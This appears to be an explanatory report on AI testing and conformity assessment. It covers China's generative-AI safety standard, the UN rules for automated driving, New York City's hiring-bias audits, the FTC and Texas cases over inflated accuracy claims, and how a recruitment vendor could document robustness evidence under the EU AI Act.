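The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly targets those that could influence public opinion. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but Chinese regulators require such services to register, and one of the standard's stated purposes is to support registration.

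The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, of which 17 concern political, violent or otherwise illegal content and discrimination. Most of the others concern business conduct and the rights of individuals, such as privacy. Only two, which apply to sensitive services such as medical information, concern answers that are grossly inaccurate or useless. A pass is therefore mostly evidence about forbidden content and only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

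The provider has to write three banks of questions and update them at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

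The third bank includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. Without it, a model could pass by refusing every question, since that would earn full marks on the other two banks. The 90 per cent pass mark is in the main text of the standard, but the sample sizes and refusal percentages appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference".

At the prescribed sample sizes, the usual formula gives these margins of error for services that score exactly the pass mark:

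1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 1.9 percentage points

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) = 2.5 percentage points

A service that would give acceptable answers to 89 per cent of such questions therefore has about a 17 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000, and one that would do so for 91 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of failing. The standard sets no limit on attempts. If the first service took the test five times with independent samples, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is at least 90 per cent, a service would need about 916 acceptable answers instead of 900.

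The margin of 1.9 points applies to the wider population of questions that the bank represents. If the claim is only about a bank of 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it and the margin falls to about 1.3 points.

The pass mark applies to the average score over all the risks, so a model can pass despite failing completely on some of them. Each of the 17 political, violent and discriminatory risks needs at least 50 questions, which is 2.5 per cent of a bank of 2,000. A model could fail every question on three of these risks and still score about 92.5 per cent, if it made no other mistakes.

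The 90 per cent also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. This prevents a keyword filter from hiding a badly trained model, but the score does not show what users see. The provider must reassess the model after every important update.

All services must meet the same pass marks but are tested on different questions, so scores of 94 per cent for one and 91 per cent for another do not show which is safer. The provider may also train the model on a bank of risky questions, and the standard does not require a separate bank for the final test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

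### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted rules for cars that can do all the driving in at least some conditions. According to UN News (2026), these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations are for members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. The other version is a template for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to put it into national law.

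The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to use on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says this system is subject to audit.

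The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments for them and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car always stops for a school bus with flashing red lights. The argument would be that the car recognises such buses in all lighting conditions in which it may drive, and that it always stops when it recognises one. The evidence would come from simulations, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations and other test methods are credible.

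The approval authority reviews the safety case and can run its own tests to check it. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on choosing these tests, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under this proposal, the assessor may start from the system's description or the manufacturer's safety claims, may use simulation, and may choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the domain of use. GlobalAutoRegs also reports two proposals from SAE, an engineers' association. The first is that an assessor should be able to name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for further tests. The second describes the purpose of the official tests as checking the accuracy of the manufacturer's own, except for road tests, which nobody can repeat exactly.

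These official tests can expose a false claim, but they cannot show that a failure is rare. Even if a system passes ten runs of one situation on a track, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 26 per cent. Showing that failures are rare through driving alone could take 275 million miles by RAND's calculation, which is why regulators do not simply require it.

The rules do not prescribe a number of tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The comparison with a human driver is also partly up to the manufacturer. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the competent and careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how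 they have defined and applied it.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report significant safety events. Because crashes are rare, the European Commission has studied whether warning signs could reveal problems earlier. It used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to see how well two measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. When a random crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the crash is ranked as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time using the distance to the vehicle in front, and about 83 per cent using the time left before a collision. Such measures can help an authority decide where to look, but a change in them does not prove that a car has become more dangerous.

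Governments are discussing gaps in the rules. A British paper of September 2026 lists requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. In October, Japan raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding what to do. Such a car's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. The drafters plan to adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after the regulation can enter into force, so the first assessors may have only a draft.

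In the United States, the template has no legal effect unless regulators adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the template, but can give notice if they cannot. China is preparing its own regulation, which is more detailed than the UN text.

### New York City's bias audits

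New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring decisions to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates that they use such a tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit does not have to examine consistency or robustness.

The central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the recruitment product selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women for interview, the ratio for women is 0.34/0.40, or 0.85. Auditors calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 still complies if it publishes the audit. However, American regulators have long treated a ratio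 below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and the employer may face a claim under discrimination law.

A product that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1. Like average accuracy, impact ratios miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a new CV layout reversed ten selections and ten rejections among 100 men, and the same numbers among 100 women. The decision would change for 40 of the 200 applicants, but the impact ratios would stay the same.

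For tools that give a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss unfairness at the cut-off. Equal shares of men and women may score above a median of 52, giving a ratio of 1. But if 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women reach the recruitment product's cut-off of 60, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.67.

The city has also struggled to find out who is breaking the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city's consumer protection department handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports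 that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may not use such a tool. Applicants often do not know which is true, so few can complain. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

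Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, require employers to give notice of AI use and ban its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator and its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications ranged from medical summaries to customer chatbots. Each pair decided which risks mattered and how to measure them, because the organisers did not prescribe a common test.

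The testers found it hard to choose what to test. General benchmarks were little help in judging whether a hospital's summaries were accurate enough for its doctors, so the testers had to ask the people who would rely on the output which mistakes would be harmful. The recruitment vendor would need to ask recruiters the same question, and they might care far more about a missing licence than about a clumsy sentence.

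Few participants had suitable test data. Past records often contained confidential information or lacked correct answers, and they included few rare cases. Testers used language models to generate more cases, but people who knew the field still had to check that these were realistic.

Final outputs alone often did not show why an application had failed, so testers also examined intermediate results where the deployer allowed it, such as the documents a chatbot retrieved before it answered.

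Many pairs in the pilot used language models to grade outputs because people could not read them all. The pairs found they first had to compare the models' grades with human ones. The pilot produced practical advice but no scores that buyers could use to compare products. Singapore turned it into a continuing programme in July 2025.

### A detector advertised as 98 per cent accurate

Authorities can also act against a company whose product does not perform as advertised. Ordinary consumer law already forbids misleading claims, so they do not need a special AI law.

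The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent tests on general-purpose text had found the tool to be 53 per cent accurate, and that the model had been trained to assess only academic writing. Workado had told customers that the training material was broader and included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

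The 53 per cent figure applies to the kinds of text that customers were likely to submit. A high score on academic writing could be accurate and still mislead a marketing firm, so the advertisement needed to state which kind of text its percentage applied to.

Refuting a claim of 98 per cent accuracy takes far fewer tests than supporting it. If a tester tried 30 texts and the detector classified 16 correctly, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would run from 36 to 70 per cent, well below the claimed figure.

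Even a correct accuracy figure of 98 per cent could have misled a teacher. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 98 per cent of both AI-written and human-written essays, and a teacher submits 1,000 essays, of which 50 are AI-written. The detector would flag 49 of the AI-written essays and 19 written by students, so about 28 per cent of the accusations would be false. A seller should therefore report the error rates for AI-written and human-written essays separately.

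The FTC finalized the settlement in August 2025. Workado paid no fine, but it may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order does not specify a sample size or an error rate, so what counts as enough evidence depends on the claim.

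### A claim of less than one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, or less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that these figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented the rate accurately. The Attorney General did not publish his own measurement of the rate.

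The zero-failure formula shows how much testing the claim would need. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the number of clean outputs must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) = 299,572

If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking about 300,000 summaries would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. A test plan that allowed one severe error would need about 474,000 summaries.

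A language model could do most of the grading, but it would miss some errors. If it caught 90 per cent of them, the test would need about 333,000 summaries without a confirmed error. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good summaries, clinicians would have to check about 3,300 of them. A large company could do this, provided the product does not change during the test and somebody has measured how well the grader detects severe errors.

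The number of summaries needed also depends on what the company counts. If the claim means one severe error per 100,000 statements, and each summary contains 20 statements, it allows about one faulty summary in 5,000. About 15,000 clean summaries would then be enough. Hospitals reading the advertisement could easily assume it means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, which is 20 times as strict. The word "severe" is also open to interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether it covers a wrong dose that a nurse would probably notice.

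Years of use without complaints would not establish the rate either, because staff do not notice or report every error. But a hospital could find strong evidence against the claim by checking only 3,000 summaries. If the true rate were 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries, fewer than 1 in 2,000 samples of that size would contain two or more.

The settlement imposed no fine. For five years, if Pieces advertises a measure of its product's performance, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Disclosure helps because a hospital that knows the definition, the sample and the number of errors can repeat the calculation above.

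### Fixed tests or case-by-case assessment

If an authority sets the questions, the grading and the pass mark, a company can find out before launch whether its product will comply, and buyers can compare products on the same test. The authority can also treat all companies alike without employing a specialist in every kind of product. China's standard has only some of these advantages because each provider writes its own questions.

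A fixed test works best when products do the same job and experts agree on what counts as failure. Every self-driving car should stop for a child in the road, so a standard track test for this is reasonable. Generative products vary much more. A standard set of CVs for office jobs would be a poor test of a recruitment product for hospitals, and a 90 per cent pass mark could be too strict for a brainstorming tool and far too lax for an insulin pump.

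The UN approach can fit the test to the product, but the result then depends on the assessor, since authorities may differ in how many extra tests they ask for. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so manufacturers have a reason to apply to a less demanding authority. Shared guidance should reduce the differences, but a manufacturer whose application fails may still struggle to tell what would have been enough. Most providers of high-risk systems face a similar uncertainty under the EU's AI Act, because they set their own thresholds and learn only later whether an authority accepts them.

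Published questions also let companies tune their products to the test. An authority can check for this by adding new, secret questions. For example, a product might give acceptable answers to 95 per cent of 300 published questions but only 80 per cent of 300 new ones. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions may be harder, which the authority can check by giving both sets to a model released before the first set was published. If that model scores about the same on both, tuning is the more likely explanation.

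Tuning is still possible under case-by-case assessment. A manufacturer that chooses its own scenarios can leave out the ones its car handles badly, and an assessor who only reads the safety case may not notice. The safeguard is for the assessor to choose tests the manufacturer has not seen, which is why SAE's proposal on missing situations matters.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to a UN working group that regulators oversee how manufacturers manage AI instead of writing AI tests for each product. Manufacturers would then not need a new approval for every model update, which would suit software that changes every month. But good procedures do not guarantee a good update, as Waymo's school-bus fix showed, so an authority would still need to test some updates itself.

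For most AI products, the best compromise is to fix the method and vary the cases. For recruitment products, an authority could prescribe the number of applications, the permitted changes of layout, the statistical method and a maximum flip rate. It could draw new applications for each test from the occupations the product serves, and set separate limits for groups such as people with long career gaps. Vendors would know the rules in advance but would not see the applications. Scores from different occupations would still not be strictly comparable, and the authority would have to pay people who know each occupation to check the cases.

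## How results are reported as evidence of conformity

The AI Act sets neither the tests nor the pass marks for a recruitment product, so the vendor has to choose both and justify them in writing. Suppose version 4.2 failed its layout test, with 31 changed decisions in 500, and the vendor then rewrote the file converter and released version 4.3. The vendor submits 1,200 applications to the new version twice, once with the original CV and once with a copy in a different layout. The decision changes for 18 applicants, or 1.5 per cent. The vendor has to present this result so that an employer, an assessor or a public authority can check it.

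### Where a test result goes

Most of the detail belongs in the technical documentation, which the vendor must write before the product goes on sale and then keep up to date. Under Annex IV of the Act, the vendor must describe its test procedures, test data and metrics, explain why those metrics suit the product, and include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. On a natural reading, "all" means that a vendor that ran the layout test four times and passed once has to include four reports.

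The same Annex requires the documentation to state which version of the product it covers, how the vendor used other companies' pre-trained models, which changes the vendor has planned, and how accurate the product is for particular groups of people.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use, which employers see, to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect them. A good way to declare the layout result would be: "In 1,200 English-language applications for office jobs, a new CV layout changed the interview decision for 18 applicants (1.5 per cent). We did not test scanned CVs." Declaring it as "98.5 per cent robust" would be poor, because the reader could not tell what changed or what counted as a failure.

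The declaration of conformity is a short signed statement that the product complies with the Act. It identifies the product, the provider, any harmonised standards the provider used and any notified body that took part. It contains no test results, but by signing it the provider takes responsibility for compliance.

The provider must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. But the 1,200 CVs are personal data, so the vendor may have to delete them much sooner, and nobody could then repeat the test exactly. Testing with anonymised copies from the start reduces this problem, provided that removing names and addresses does not disturb the layout.

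### A complete record

Each robustness claim needs its own record in the technical documentation. For the layout test, it could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A change in a CV's layout, but not its content, moves no more than 2 applicants in 100 across the cut-off |
| Version | Product 4.3, with the scoring model of 3 March 2026, file converter 2.1 and a cut-off of 60 |
| Domain of use | English-language applications for office jobs, sent as Word files or PDFs |
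| Perturbation | One-column CVs become two-column CVs, and the reverse. Software compares the wording of every pair, and two people read 100 pairs |
| Sample | 1,260 applications, drawn at random from 40,000 that nine employers received in the first half of 2026. The vendor used none of them to develop the product |
| Exclusions | 60 password-protected files, under a rule set before the test. This leaves 1,200 pairs |
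| Threshold | 2 per cent, set on 1 October 2026. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval must be below it |
| Result | 18 changed decisions, or 1.5 per cent (95 per cent interval: 0.9 to 2.4 per cent). Eleven applicants lost an interview and seven gained one |
| Identical files | Submitting the same file twice changed 1 decision in 1,200 |
| Conclusion | The test does not yet support the claim |
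| Not covered | Scans, other languages, other kinds of job, and the written summaries |
| Testers | Two employees who did not work on the converter, with their signatures and the dates of the test |
| Retest | When the scoring model, converter or cut-off changes, when customers recruit for new kinds of job, and after 12 months in any case |

The exclusions can matter more than anything else in the record. Leaving out password-protected files is reasonable, because the vendor cannot change the layout of a file it cannot open. But if the vendor had left out 60 files because the converter crashed on the new layout, those would be failures, and counting them would give a failure rate of 6.2 per cent (78 out of 1,260). An assessor should therefore ask how many applications the vendor drew, as well as how many it reported on.

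### The measured rate and the upper limit

The measured rate of 1.5 per cent is below the 2 per cent threshold, but the exact interval, calculated from the probabilities of each possible count instead of a bell curve, reaches 2.4 per cent. A product that really changed 2 per cent of decisions would produce 18 or fewer changes in about one test in eight.

The product would have passed with up to 24 changes if the vendor had required only the measured rate to meet the threshold, but the stricter rule in the record allows at most 14. The table shows how often products with different true rates would pass a test of 1,200 pairs under each rule.

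| True rate of changed decisions | Passes if the measured rate is at most 2% | Passes if the whole interval is below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | over 99% | 77% |
| 1.5% | 93% | 21% |
| 2.0% | 55% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 15% | under 1% |

The lenient rule wrongly approves about one in seven products that change 2.5 per cent of decisions, and the strict rule wrongly rejects most products that change 1.5 per cent, even though they meet the claim.

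For the recruitment product, the upper limit of the interval should decide whether it passes. The vendor chooses the size of the test and could gain from a small one under the lenient rule. A single change in 50 pairs gives a measured rate of 2 per cent, but the interval then reaches almost 11 per cent. Layout tests also need no human grader, because software can compare the two decisions. If the vendor tested 3,200 pairs and 48 decisions changed, the rate would still be 1.5 per cent, but the interval would end just below 2 per cent. The vendor should plan for about 5,700 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of passing if the true rate is 1.5 per cent.

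The strict rule is impractical where cases are scarce. If the vendor can find only 40 applicants with a single name, the upper limit on the rate of changed decisions is about 9 per cent even when none of the 40 decisions changes. The honest course is to report the interval and send such applications to a recruiter.

An authority that wants to prove the vendor's claim false needs the lower end of the interval to be above 2 per cent. With eighteen changes in 1,200, the lower end is well below that. The result neither establishes nor refutes the claim, and a record should allow for an inconclusive finding. The vendor can then run a larger test on new applications, under a plan written beforehand.

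### What an authority can see or repeat

Because recruitment products fall under internal control, an outsider may first read this record after the product has been on sale for some time. The national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and access to the training, validation and testing data. It can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority to organise a test if the documentation is not enough to establish whether the product has breached those rights.

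An authority could start by resubmitting the vendor's own 1,200 pairs. Nearly all the decisions should match the record, since only one decision changed when the files were identical in the original test. Many mismatches would suggest that the authority has a different version or that the record is wrong. This repeat does not test the vendor's claim about applicants in general, which requires new applications from the same kinds of employer.

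It also needs enough new pairs. If it tests 600 and finds 15 changes, its rate is 2.5 per cent, compared with the vendor's 1.5 per cent, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14 per cent of the time if the true rates were the same. Testing a layout that the vendor did not use, such as a table, may reveal more. A high rate there would suggest that the vendor fixed the converter only for two columns, although the claim covers any change of layout.

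### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards could settle many of these choices. According to the European Commission, if a product follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, a public authority that doubts the product's conformity has to disprove it. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, quality management and conformity assessment.

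One of them, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has been cited in the Official Journal. It is the first standard made to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision citing it.

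EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. The draft reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on verification and validation, the supply chain, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale. A vendor that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for a quality management system, as far as the standard covers them, but not the robustness requirement in Article 15. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* separates controls, which are safeguards in a company's procedures, from tests, which measure how the system behaves. A vendor could follow every procedure in EN 18286 and still sell a product that changes 6 per cent of its decisions when the layout changes.

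The standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind. They belong to a series called prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft), and Part 2 was originally going to cover both subjects. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed only three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute's page for Part 5, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. The old title of Part 2 could mislead buyers, because DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, although its summary describes a standard on transparency.

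The standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was also still in development in July, so the vendor may have to prepare its evidence for the December 2027 deadline before any of these standards is ready.

For testing, the vendor can use ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international specification from November 2025. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as applying an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, with tests chosen according to the system's risks. The risk that the converter mixes up two columns, for example, might lead the vendor to the layout test. Neither this specification, ISO's draft on robustness nor the Spanish guide gives a presumption of conformity. But Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe its own solutions in detail and list the other standards and specifications it used. Citing these documents shows that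 the vendor did not invent its method to suit its product.

The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard.

### Who sets the threshold

For now, the vendor sets the figure of 2 per cent, and it should record its reasons. If employers receive 100,000 applications a year through the product, 2 per cent means 2,000 people would get a different decision with another layout. The vendor might argue that this is a third of the rate in version 4.2. An authority could reply that a rival product collects the same facts through an online form, where layout hardly matters. The Act ties what is appropriate to the state of the art, so the comparison with the rival is a stronger argument than the comparison with version 4.2.

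A European standard could take the decision away from individual vendors, though it might not set a number. Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to specify what evidence a robustness claim needs, rather than impose one test, metric or threshold on every system. This seems right for a standard that has to cover both insulin pumps and CV scoring. A later standard for recruitment alone could reasonably set a maximum flip rate.

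If committees do set thresholds, the public has an interest in how they reach them. A threshold of 2 per cent would affect job applicants, for example, but few of them sit on standards committees. The Commission says that the experts who draft the AI standards come from industry, society and academia, and that its own representatives attend meetings but do not draft. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about this work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

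### What auditors agree on

The survey by Owotogbe and colleagues is the most detailed evidence so far of what people in the field expect from a robustness audit. The researchers selected 74 studies from 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from them. They then invited 1,720 people, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate the requirements. Only 143 replied, and 128 of the responses were usable.

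Agreement with the requirements averaged 81.2 per cent. Checking the quality of the test data (87.5 per cent) and documenting risks, evidence and conclusions (86.7 per cent) were among the most popular. Support was lowest, at 71.9 per cent, for deciding whom to involve in an audit according to the risks they face. Independent review had 75.8 per cent support, and a fifth of respondents were neutral about it.

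The sample limits what these percentages mean. Forty per cent of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 41 per cent had one to three years. More than half were aged 18 to 24. People who care about robustness were probably more likely to reply, and it is easy to agree that an audit should check its data. Deloitte, which sells audit services, helped to fund the research, though the researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis.

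The requirement on external components came from the comments of two respondents after the ratings were complete, so nobody has rated it.

The main limitation is that a survey measures support for these requirements, not whether audits built on them work. To test whether they work, Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing the tests they choose and the conclusions they reach. If two auditors with the same guidance disagreed about whether version 4.3 meets its claim, the guidance would need more detail.

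### Independent and competent auditors

The draft of EN 18286 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process, but the definition includes audits by the company's own staff. Independence here means that the people who judge the work did not do it. For the layout test, someone other than the converter's developers should draw the sample of applications, apply the exclusion rule and write the conclusion.

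An employee who audits the company's own system can come under pressure when a sale depends on the result. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an audit disclose who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor helped to build or run the system, and any other relationship that could affect the conclusion. They note that internal auditors may know the system better, while external ones may be freer to criticise it.

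An outside firm still has a conflict of interest, because the company under audit usually pays it. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. To address this, the EU uses accreditation, in which a public authority in each country checks and monitors these bodies.

The European Commission's AI Office has begun to define independence more precisely for outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal does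 not apply to recruitment products, but an employer choosing an auditor could ask about the same points.

Competence may be harder to find. The layout test needs someone who understands intervals and paired data, someone who can tell whether a changed CV still has the same content, and someone who knows what Article 15 requires. Outside firms that offer all this are still uncommon. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market but said third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it.

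### Evidence about a rented model

The layout record doesn't depend on the rented language model, which plays no part in the score, but a record for the summaries would. Suppose the vendor claims that the summary leaves out a required licence in no more than 1 per cent of cases. The evidence for that claim would lapse if the supplier replaced the model.

Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that an audit identify such external components, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the product, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. They suggest that auditors use a bill of materials, a list of the software, models and datasets in a product. For the summaries, the list should include the settings, the vendor's prompt and the supplier's name for the exact model version.

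The supplier's own test results are of limited use here, because a model's good performance at summarising documents is little evidence of how it handles CVs that have passed through this vendor's converter and filter. The vendor can run its own tests without seeing inside the model, but it cannot establish why the model leaves out licences or whether the supplier trained it on similar CVs.

Above all, the vendor needs the supplier to provide a dated version that stays available for a known period, and to give notice before it changes. The vendor can secure both in the written agreement that the amended Act requires. If the supplier offers only a model that changes without notice, the vendor should limit its claim to the dates of the test and check the summaries often, or find another supplier.

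### When an update voids the evidence

An update can invalidate some of the evidence without affecting the rest. The vendor can work out which results still hold by checking what each one depends on.

| Change | Layout test of the score | Tests of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| New file converter | Repeat | Repeat |
| Retrained scoring model | Repeat | Still valid |
| New language model from the supplier | Still valid | Repeat |
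| Cut-off moves from 60 to 65 | Recount from the saved scores | Still valid |
| Customers start to recruit warehouse staff | Test the new applicants | Test the new applicants |

The fourth row is a reason to save the scores as well as the decisions. With both scores for each of the 1,200 pairs, the vendor can count the pairs that straddle 65 without running the product again. In the last row, the product has not changed, but the evidence covers only office jobs.

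The law requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the product's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new converter might do neither. But the vendor cannot tell whether an update has affected robustness until it repeats the test, so retesting has to come before any decision on whether the update is a substantial modification.

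Some practitioners in the survey warned against a full reassessment after every minor change, and Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that the effort should match the risk and the size of the change. The amount of work each test takes matters too. The layout test runs automatically, so the vendor can repeat it for every release. People have to read the summaries to test them, so the vendor could save those tests for releases that change the converter, the prompt, the filter or the language model. The vendor should also draw new applications from time to time, to avoid tuning the product to the same 1,200 pairs.

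### Internal control, for and against

The best argument for letting the vendor assess its own product is that the vendor knows the product and has access to all of it except the rented model. It can test a new version the day it is ready, while an outside body may need weeks to understand the converter. A vendor that releases monthly updates could hardly wait for a certificate each time. There may also be too few qualified assessors for all the products the Act covers, and a hurried assessment by outsiders who have never worked in recruitment might add little.

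*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* points out that internal control, like assessment by a notified body, requires verifiable evidence from design through to monitoring after sale. The vendor signs a declaration that the product complies and risks a fine if it has breached its duties.

The case against self-assessment is that the company chooses the threshold, sample, exclusions and testers, and profits if the product passes. Even if every choice is defensible, the result may be too favourable. For example, a vendor could draw its applications from employers who ask for a standard CV template, and honestly report a very low flip rate. Rejected applicants cannot challenge this, because they see neither the record nor the decision they would have received with another layout. The authority can, but usually only after people have lost interviews, and only if it has a reason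 to look.

An outside assessor who only read the file would miss much of this, as with safety cases for cars, so someone else has to choose new applications and rerun the test. Internal control is therefore acceptable for the recruitment product if authorities regularly do this for a random selection of products, without waiting for complaints. If they lack the staff or money, the argument for moving recruitment to the notified-body route becomes much stronger, provided that the notified bodies run their own tests.
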